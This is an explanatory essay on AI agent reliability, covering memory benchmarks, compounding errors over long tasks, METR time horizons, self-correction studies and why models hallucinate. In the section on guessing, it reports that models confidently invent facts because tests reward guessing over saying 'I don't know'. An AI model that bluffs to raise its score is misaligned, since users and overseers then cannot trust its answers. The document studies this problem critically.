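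These results suggest that forgetting is not inevitable, but they come from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Hope would also raise the cost of serving individual users, because almost all of its weights can change in each session. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned that Google could use Titans in future Gemini models.

### How well memory systems recall facts

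Most memory tests consist of questions about earlier conversations. LongMemEval has 500 questions that test five abilities: finding a detail, combining details from several conversations, reasoning about dates, detecting that a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the information isn't there. Users in its conversations usually reveal facts indirectly. For example, someone who has bought a car might only ask for help with insurance. The standard history is about 115,000 tokens long, and a harder version has about 1.5 million.

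GPT-4o answered 87% of questions correctly when it received only the conversations that contained the answer, but only 61% when it received the full 115,000-token history. Finding the right passage therefore matters a great deal, but the model still made mistakes when it had nothing irrelevant to read. Wu and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points by presenting the retrieved passages in a more structured format and having models take notes on them. They also found that reducing conversations to separate facts lowered accuracy overall, though it helped with questions that spanned several conversations.

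Later systems do better. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports published LongMemEval scores of roughly 68% to 85%, depending on the system, the model and the version of the test. It also points out that every answer in LongMemEval is a fact somebody stated in the conversation. The test measures whether a system can retrieve what an employee said about Hartley, so a system with a top score can still do very badly at learning how she makes decisions.

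In *REMem*, Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026) built a system for remembering events. It writes a short, dated summary, or gist, of each event, extracts simple facts such as who did what to whom, and links the gists and facts in a network. To answer a question, the model can search the network several times, follow links and restrict the results to a range of dates. In the Friday example, it could follow links from the warehouse to Hartley, then to euros.

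Researchers tested REMem with GPT-4.1 mini on two sets of questions about conversations, LoCoMo and REALTALK, and two about dated facts, Complex-TR and Test of Time. The table gives the better result from two versions of REMem and the better result from two plain searches. Mem0 is a widely used memory system that extracts facts and updates them.

| Test | REMem | Whole text in context | Plain search | Mem0 |
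|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 77.5% | 76.7% | 73.0% | 49.7% |
| REALTALK | 65.3% | 65.1% | 59.5% | 14.3% |
| Complex-TR | 89.6% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 41.0% |
| Test of Time | 93.1% | 79.7% | 70.3% | not tested |

On questions about conversations, REMem did about as well as a model given the full text. That is still useful, because the version that scored best there used about 900 tokens per LoCoMo question, compared with 26,000 for the full text. REMem's big gains came on questions that required reasoning about time. But those questions test reasoning about dated facts, such as where a mathematician worked between 1941 and 1945, rather than an agent's memory of its own work.

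REMem still makes mistakes after finding the right part of the record. When asked for someone's favourite video game, it answered "Catan", which was only one of his interests. Mistakes of this general kind made up 46% of a sample of its errors on LoCoMo. It also recognised only 57% of the questions that had no answer in the conversation, though Mem0 recognised 8%.

### Whether later work improves

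Recalling that Hartley wants euros is different from producing a better estimate because of it. A few studies come closer to testing the second.

Terranova and colleagues let a model learn from its own attempts. GPT-4o mini answered the questions about one LoCoMo conversation, saw the correct answers, and wrote a reflection on each attempt. When it worked on the other nine conversations, software retrieved the three most similar attempts and their reflections. In another version, the model used its mistakes to rewrite its general instructions.

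| Method | Tokens per question | Answer in one place | Answer in several places | No answer available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 23,132 | 31.8 | 19.9 | 52.9 |
| Search | 649 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 84.3 |
| Search and reflections | 969 | 32.2 | 40.7 | 77.6 |
| Search and rewritten instructions | 669 | 15.6 | 13.2 | 93.1 |

The first two score columns measure how closely the wording of the model's answer matches the correct answer, out of 100. The last column gives the percentage of cases in which the model correctly answered that it had no information.

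Reflections clearly helped the model answer questions that required several pieces of information. It improved from experience without any change to its weights, which is some evidence against Patel's claim that notes cannot pass on a skill. But answering questions is a narrow skill, and the model had an answer key. At work, an employee would usually have to provide the corrections.

The rewritten instructions made the model better at admitting that it had no information but much worse at everything else in the table, as one would expect if it had learned to give up too easily. The same method helped when the task was to summarise real meetings, so the problem was the lesson the model drew in this case.

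*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, Meta, 2026) tests whether memory helps an agent during a long task. At each step, a second model reads the last eight messages and updates a store of facts, failed attempts and successful fixes. It then either sends the agent a short reminder or sends nothing.

In one customer-service task, a passenger claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but the airline's records listed him as a regular member. The agent without a memory model paid him compensation based on his claim, while the agent with one got a reminder to trust the records.

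On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 32 of 85 tasks (37.6%) without the memory model and 39 (45.9%) with it. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 went from 37 to 39, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The memory model was Opus 4.6, so a more capable model was monitoring Sonnet's work. To find out what memory contributed, the researchers tested several variations of the setup on 278 customer-service tasks, with Sonnet as the agent.

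| Help for the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| The whole memory store at every step | 58.6% |
| Reminders from a model with no memory store | 60.8% |
| Ordinary retrieval with Mem0 | 60.8% |
| A reminder from memory at every step | 61.5% |
| Reminders from memory only when useful | 61.2% |

On average, a second model with no memory store produced almost the whole gain, and the full system completed about one more task. The store's effect varied widely by type of task, though. The agent completed 78% of the airline tasks with the store and 62% without it. On the telecoms tasks, it completed 58% with the store and 67% without it. Memory may help where an agent has to apply rules it read much earlier, but this experiment is weak evidence that memory explains the overall improvement.

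A model may need training to give useful reminders. When Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, took over the job without special training, the agent it was helping did slightly worse on a set of command-line tasks than it had alone. After training, Qwen3.5-27B helped the agent.

Neither study includes a case like Monday's correction and Friday's estimate. The Meta study measures whether an agent uses earlier information within a single task. In the other study, the reflections help with more questions of the same kind.

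### A score of zero for long-term memory

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, propose a test that does include such cases. They divide human intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each. One of these, long-term memory storage, covers linking new pieces of information (4%), remembering the gist of stories and events (3%), and remembering things exactly (3%).

Some of their examples require only recall, such as repeating an address the user mentioned earlier that day. Others require the model to do later work differently, such as formatting a balance sheet to match a standard discussed earlier in the week. This second category also includes applying a user's corrections consistently and without prompting, which is what the employee wants on Friday.

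GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5, two years later, scored 57%, with large gains in mathematics and reasoning, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage.

The zeros probably reflect a different idea of what counts as memory from the one behind the 2024 test of ChatGPT's notes, in which it scored 58%. Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and retrieval "contortions" that hide a missing ability, and they suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the weights. That is a reasonable standard for comparing a machine with a human mind, but an employer would care only that the estimate came out in euros, wherever the correction was stored. They also say that their score does not directly predict automation.

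The scores are also old. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page in August 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when it runs in an agent harness.

### Newman's objections to retrieval

In 2023 Newman argued that text databases were a poor substitute for human memory because a model could not edit them, the records had no structure, and searches were bad at association. Newer systems have dealt with these problems to different degrees.

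**Editing** is now routine, but it has not made memory reliable. The memory model in the Meta study can add and delete records, and Mem0 updates its own. But ChatGPT overwrote facts it needed, and Shu and colleagues found that Mem0 discarded most of the statements it had extracted, which helps to explain why it did worse on LoCoMo than a plain search. REMem keeps contradictory records and dates them, so a model can work out which is current. For the employee, it could keep both "euros for Hartley, Monday" and "dollars for another client, Wednesday". Editing less and dating records better may be the best answer to Newman's objection.

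**Structured memory** now exists too, and it helps most with complicated questions. REMem beat plain search by nearly 9 percentage points on Complex-TR and by 4.5 on LoCoMo. Its simple dated summaries helped most. Removing them cut the LoCoMo score of the version that searches repeatedly from 76.2% to 48.9%, while removing the extracted facts lowered it only to 74.1%.

**Association** remains the hardest. By searching repeatedly, a system can now follow a chain from one record to another. On Test of Time, REMem scored 93.1% when it could search several times and 72.5% when it could search once. But in all four tests, the question is about the past, which gives the search a place to start. On Friday, the employee asks for an estimate without mentioning currency, so the search has no such starting point.

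The reminders in the Meta study come closest to unprompted recall, since the memory model itself determines when an old fact is relevant. However, it selects from the records of one task, while a person may need information from months ago in a different setting.

A company can work around part of the problem by filing notes under obvious headings. If its software loads everything under "Hartley" whenever a Hartley job comes up, the model's input will include the line about euros. A note about Newman's parking problem is harder to file usefully, because nothing in the request indicates which heading to load.

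## How small errors add up over a long task

A model with every relevant note in front of it will still make mistakes, and on a long task even rare mistakes become a problem. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting the first two steps right is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting all of them right is

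*P* = *p*^*n*.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

If a check after each step catches and repairs 90% of the mistakes, the chance of a lasting mistake at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. Some mistakes still get through, so the success rate over 1,000 steps falls to about 37%, the same as over 100 steps without the check.

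### What can go wrong with the check

This calculation assumes that repairs work, that false alarms do no harm, and that errors are independent. The first two assumptions matter a great deal, as the invented cases below show.

| Arrangement | Lasting mistakes per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1% | 37% |
| Check catches 90% of mistakes, and every repair works | 0.1% | 90% |
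| Same check, but half the repairs fail | 0.55% | 58% |
| Same check with working repairs, but it also flags 5% of correct steps and the model spoils half of those | 2.6% | 7% |

When the check flags a correct step by mistake, redoing the step only wastes time if the model gets the same answer, but the model may also change a right answer to a wrong one. The check prevents mistakes on only 0.9% of steps, so it causes more mistakes than it prevents if it spoils more than about 0.9% of correct steps.

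Errors can be correlated in two ways. First, they may cluster in certain tasks. If half the tasks are free of mistakes and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average rate is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step tasks succeed instead of 37%. Second, the check may repeat the model's mistake. If the model writes an estimate in dollars when the client wanted another currency, and the check also treats dollars as correct, checking every line won't help. If one task in five has a shared mistake of this kind, the success rate cannot exceed 80%, however well the check catches other errors.

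A check can be useful even when mistakes can't be repaired automatically. Suppose it stops the work whenever it catches one. Over 100 steps, the model finishes correctly 37% of the time, stops and asks for help about 59% of the time, and finishes with a hidden mistake about 4% of the time. Of the jobs it finishes, 90% are right, the same as with perfect repairs. The customer-support agent needed this kind of check to pass on the right tickets, though a person then has to deal with all the jobs that stopped.

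### LeCun's argument that models must drift into error

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the same formula to individual tokens in posts reproduced in the Japanese note *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. He reasons that if any token has probability *e* of taking the model out of the "tree" of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. He argues that training can reduce *e* but not eliminate it, and concludes that a solution would require models that do not generate text one token after another. LeCun was still calling token-by-token models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

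If *e* is one in a thousand, a reply of 400 tokens is correct 67% of the time. A reply of 30,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a reasoning model, has less than a one in a trillion chance of being correct.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from. A wrong token takes the model out of LeCun's tree only if nothing it writes afterwards can correct the answer. If the model that wrote 27,660 instead of 27,760 while multiplying 347 by 286 rereads its steps, it can write that the line is wrong and redo it. One participant in the discussion under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* argues that written reasoning allows this kind of correction, so errors need not keep accumulating.

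Even a modest ability to recover from errors can keep a model on track for most of a long task. Suppose a model goes off track with probability *e* at each step and, once off track, returns with probability *r* at each step. In the long run it goes off track as often as it returns, so the share of time it is on track is *r*/(*e* + *r*). If *e* is 1% and *r* is 20%, that share is about 95%, however long the task. If *r* is zero, the model eventually goes off track for good, as LeCun says.

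Reasoning models are good evidence against the version of LeCun's argument with a fixed *e*. Written reasoning made models much more accurate on the test with the middle letter of a row, although by his formula the longer output should have made them less accurate. His argument shows that a model needs some way to recover from errors, but not that a model writing one token at a time cannot have one. It applies better to actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to the wrong client.

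### Small gains per step and much longer tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. If *s* is the success rate a user requires, the longest task a model can manage has about

*H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*)

steps. For a 50% success rate, a model that is right 99% of the time per step can manage 69 steps, one that is right 99.5% of the time can manage 138, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can manage 693. A short test would show the last of these as an improvement of less than one percentage point over the first, but it can do tasks ten times as long.

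To test how models carry out long tasks, the researchers designed one that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words with a number for each, then one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Of seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, got the whole sequence right less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

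The models also became less accurate over the course of the task. To find out why, the researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more new mistakes the model made. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when all their earlier answers were correct, but they also got worse when the researchers added errors. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a series of mistakes with another.

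Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering did. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every previous answer was wrong, because they worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers. For models that did not reason, deleting old turns also helped, but telling them to check their answers didn't completely solve the problem. On ARC-AGI-3, however, keeping the earlier text helped, probably because a player of an unfamiliar game needs to remember what it has learned about the rules, while a running total depends only on the latest number.

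In a second experiment, the models received all the words at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six words. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made one mistake in about 9,750 steps and Gemini one in about 540. The difference would be hard to notice on a one-step test, where they would score 99.99% and 99.8%.

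These results are from 2025, and the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues point out that real agents choose among many possible actions, and that their measure gives no credit for correcting a mistake later. In this task, the first mistake makes the total wrong anyway. A model's tendency to repeat its errors matters more in work where mistakes can be corrected, because each mistake that a check misses makes the next one more likely.

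### Ord's half-life for AI agents

The formula can also use time instead of steps. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. The length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of this human time. If *T*₅₀ is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

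*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀).

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Setting *S*(*t*) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon that is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

The constant-failure-rate model fitted METR's early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but they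 completed more than 20%.

Claude Opus 4.5 fit the half-life model poorly. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes rather than the 93 minutes the half-life model predicts. Opus 4.5 is an extreme case, but 80% horizons are typically shorter than predicted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate implies a factor of about three.

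### Why the 80% horizon is so short

The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its 50% horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A mixture of two kinds of task, each with a constant failure rate as Ord proposed, can reproduce the figures for Opus 4.5. Suppose its half-life is 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 29 minutes on the other 40%. On 27-minute tasks, it succeeds on nearly all of the first kind and about half of the second, for 80% overall. On tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, it succeeds on 83% of the first kind but fails on almost all of the second, for 50% overall. These half-lives and proportions are invented, and other mixtures would also work. Ord had warned in a footnote that mixed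 difficulty could have this effect.

The 80% horizon is also hard to measure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's newer set of 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Where the success rate barely changes with task length, a slight change in the results can move the 80% horizon by many minutes.

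Another explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ),

where κ describes how the failure rate changes. A κ of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower one means a falling rate. He estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower failure rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human one. In February 2026 this persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate.

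He may have given it up too soon. In the two-kind example, the hard tasks mostly fail early and leave the easy ones, so the failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within each kind. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, and uses repeated runs of the same tasks instead. If each task were either always solved or never solved, two runs would both succeed as often as one run does. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the chance of both runs succeeding would be the square of the chance of one succeeding. How often both runs actually succeed therefore indicates how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

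Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate falls during a task for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggest that the rate rises at some point. In the newer data, the sign of a rising rate disappears if the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint that relies heavily on AI assistance and on assumptions the data cannot verify, but it is enough to show that Hamilton's curves are weak evidence that agents recover as they go.

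The choice of curve matters most when high reliability is required. With a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, Ord's original model gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a Weibull curve with κ at 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

### The latest time horizons

Time horizons have grown from seconds to hours since ChatGPT appeared. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May, METR estimated around 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

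The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between two people, could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

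In November 2026, METR replaced its measurements with a broader set, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set has longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress continued where software could check the answer, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

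A 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee for 12 hours. METR compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, who know nothing about the project, so the horizon leaves out the local knowledge that Patel considers so important. The tasks also come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. As Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*, METR acknowledged in its original paper that very few of the tasks penalize mistakes. An agent that can try again after a failed test has a much easier job than one whose first mistake reaches a customer.

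Work inside AI companies seems to be harder for models than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons on real work with estimates for equally capable models based on METR's trend. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam derived the estimates from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, so they are not METR's own measurements, but only a very large conversion error could account for the whole gap.

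### Better models or better checks?

If the model makes a mistake at each step with probability 1 − *p*, and a check catches and repairs a share *c* of those mistakes, the chance of a lasting mistake at each step is (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). Cutting the model's error rate to a tenth has the same effect as adding a check that catches and repairs 90% of mistakes, so the formula alone doesn't show whether scaling or error detection is better.

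Sinha and colleagues found that larger models could keep going longer, but that only reasoning stopped old errors from causing new ones. At METR, Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of unsuccessful runs and noticed that newer models adapted to their mistakes much more than an older GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and harnesses rather than to larger models. He doesn't measure their share, but his explanation is plausible for software, where a test can often reveal a mistake at once.

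Recovering from mistakes becomes more valuable as tasks get longer. To have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an uncorrected mistake, a system must average no more than one such mistake in about 9,500 steps. A model that errs once in 100 steps therefore needs a check that catches and repairs 99% of its mistakes, while one that errs once in 1,000 needs a check that catches and repairs only about 90%. A better model can rely on a weaker check, provided that its remaining mistakes aren't the ones the check tends to miss.

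## Whether models can find their own mistakes

If a model could check its own work, the check would require no other software and no employee's time. But checking one's own work takes at least five abilities, and a model may have only some of them.

### Five abilities in one calculation

In the earlier example, the model multiplies 347 by 286 but makes one mistake, writing 27,660 instead of 27,760 for 347 × 80. It therefore answers 99,142 instead of 99,242.

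The model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 products like this one a confidence of 90%, and about 90 of them are correct, it is well calibrated even though this answer is wrong. A user then knows roughly how many answers are wrong, but not which ones.

*Detecting* the error means noticing that this particular answer is wrong. One way to check is to add up the digits of each number, repeating until only one digit is left. This turns 347 into 5 and 286 into 7. Multiplying 5 by 7 gives 35, which becomes 8, so the correct answer must also become 8. The model's answer becomes 7, so it must be wrong. This check misses some mistakes, such as 99,224, which is the correct answer with two digits swapped.

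*Locating* the error means finding the line where it happened. The same trick gives 4 for 347 × 80 but 3 for 27,660, so the error is in the line that equates them. Every other line passes.

To *correct* the error, the model has to replace 27,660 with 27,760 and redo both of the additions that depend on it.

Finally, the model may need to *stop and ask for help*. If it gets a different result every time it redoes the line, it should report this instead of choosing one. If the 286 came from a handwritten order and might be 236, it should also ask, because arithmetic can't settle that.

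Some jobs need only a few of these abilities. The customer-support agent, for example, doesn't have to locate or correct its mistakes if it can recognise the tickets it is likely to get wrong and hand them over.

### Two studies from 2023

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models improve their answers by reviewing them. The researchers asked a model a question, asked it to review its answer for problems, and then asked it to answer again in light of that review. They repeated the review once and never told the model whether its answers were right.

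| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered only 200 questions per test, so some of the smaller drops in accuracy could be due to chance, but none of the models improved. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. The common-sense test was multiple choice, and its wrong options often looked relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer could push it towards one of them.

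Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-review. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. But this meant the researchers were using the answer key, rather than the model, to identify wrong answers. On a multiple-choice question, learning that an answer is wrong also eliminates one option.

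Another reported gain, on a writing task with set requirements, came from a poor first prompt. The review instructions described the task better than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8, and reviewing its work lowered the score to 75.1.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake in each. The mistakes were clear enough that, on four of the five kinds of puzzle, people with no special training agreed almost perfectly about where they were.

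GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it found the mistake's location, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, only 53% of the time. When the models examined every step, they more often reported mistakes in solutions that had none.

The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was and had it redo the solution from that step. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, while restarting from a random step fixed between 5% and 22%. Knowing the location helped, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so the title's claim that models "can correct" errors is somewhat overstated.

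Redoing the work also spoiled up to 11% of the answers that had been right. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, it would raise a model's score from 50% to 68.6% but lower a score of 99% to 92.8%. These figures are rough, because the researchers had only 45 right answers for that puzzle. They still illustrate why a better model needs a more careful reviewer, since almost everything the reviewer changes was already right.

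### Mistakes that a model could have caught

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it cannot recognise it, or because it never rechecks. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. One example asks for 1 + 1 and supplies the answer 3. The model corrected the 3 when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

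Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's reply)/(accuracy after the same mistake from the user).

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

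Tsui cut the average blind spot by 89.3% by adding the word "Wait" after the mistake. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the mistakes in its own replies, and from 79.3% when "Wait" was added. With reasoning switched on, it recovered from 89.4%. Reasoning models in general had little or no blind spot, and some were better at correcting themselves than at correcting the user. This fits their training, which contains many examples of a writer stopping to fix an error.

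The planted mistakes make these results look better than they are. A model that would never write 1 + 1 = 3 by itself can easily recognise that this is wrong. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as if they came from the user. Even without the blind spot, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many mistakes the models could have caught unaided. It also means that getting a model to recheck its work is much easier than getting it to recognise what it got wrong.

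Models that can solve a problem can't always find the mistake in someone else's solution. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models incorrect solutions to school and competition problems and asked for the first wrong step. Most of the models were excellent at solving the school-level problems, but they still had trouble finding the mistakes, even when given a correct solution for comparison. The models included one specialised in mathematics and another designed for teaching, but the result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026, which are well ahead of them.

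### Why models guess

A model that cannot find its mistakes could still warn the user when it is unsure. After pretraining, GPT-4 had a good basis for such warnings, because the probability it gave to a multiple-choice answer closely matched how often answers with that probability were right. Reinforcement learning made the match much worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints these measurements, which OpenAI made.

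Evidence about newer models is often informal. In November 2026 Mowshowitz described Anthropic's Fable 5.2 as "dramatically underconfident" at identifying who wrote a text, because it was right 87% of the time when its confidence was 25% or more. But the model may have made most of those guesses with about 87% confidence, in which case it would be well calibrated. A proper test would measure accuracy separately for guesses made at 30%, 60% and 90% confidence.

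Kalai and colleagues try to explain why models invent facts, or "hallucinate", instead of admitting that they don't know. They trace part of the problem to pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only know the ones it has seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we can estimate, using a statistical rule due to Alan Turing, that about 20% of further mentions would be of birthdays missing from the text. A model that has learned how people write about birthdays will produce plausible dates for those missing birthdays too. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

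This does not make hallucination inevitable. A program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Claims that hallucination is unavoidable can also depend on an unusual definition. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier mathematical framework in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement not in Wikipedia. Under that definition, a true and original theorem would be a hallucination, whereas Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods.

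They argue that later training fails to remove hallucinations because most tests reward guessing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the cautious model writes "I don't know", while the bold one guesses and gets 10 right.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the bold model scores higher despite giving 30 false answers, so a company that wants a high score will prefer it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth might give partial credit. Such scoring also gives no credit for asking the user to clarify a question.

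They propose telling the model, in each question, how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is exactly 75% sure expects to gain 0.75 points and lose 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so it makes no difference whether it answers. It should answer if it is more than 75% sure and decline if it is less sure.

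The scoring argument is sound and gives companies something specific to change, but Kalai and colleagues do not train models under both scoring rules, so they cannot estimate how much of the problem comes from the tests. A penalty also helps only if the model can tell when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

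Newer models sometimes ask for a second opinion. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but had found a related new result. Claude initially doubted the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This is one favourable case that Anthropic chose to publish. Asking also helps little if the user can't answer, as with GPT-6.2 Astra's question about the video files.

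### Checks from outside the model

Anything that judges an output is a verifier, and different verifiers support different conclusions.

| Verifier | What a pass means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | The program gave the expected results in the cases tried | Untested cases and wrong expectations |
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the stated assumptions | A theorem that differs from the one intended |
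| Second model | Another model found no fault | Mistakes that both models make |
| Majority vote | One answer came up more often than the others | Mistakes that most attempts share |

Suppose a model writes a program to add up invoices in euros, and a test checks whether the program produces the known total of three invoices. If the test fails, the model learns immediately that something is wrong, and often which line the program stopped at. But a program that passes may still fail on an invoice with a refund, because the test didn't include one. Tests work best when someone who understands the job chooses the cases.

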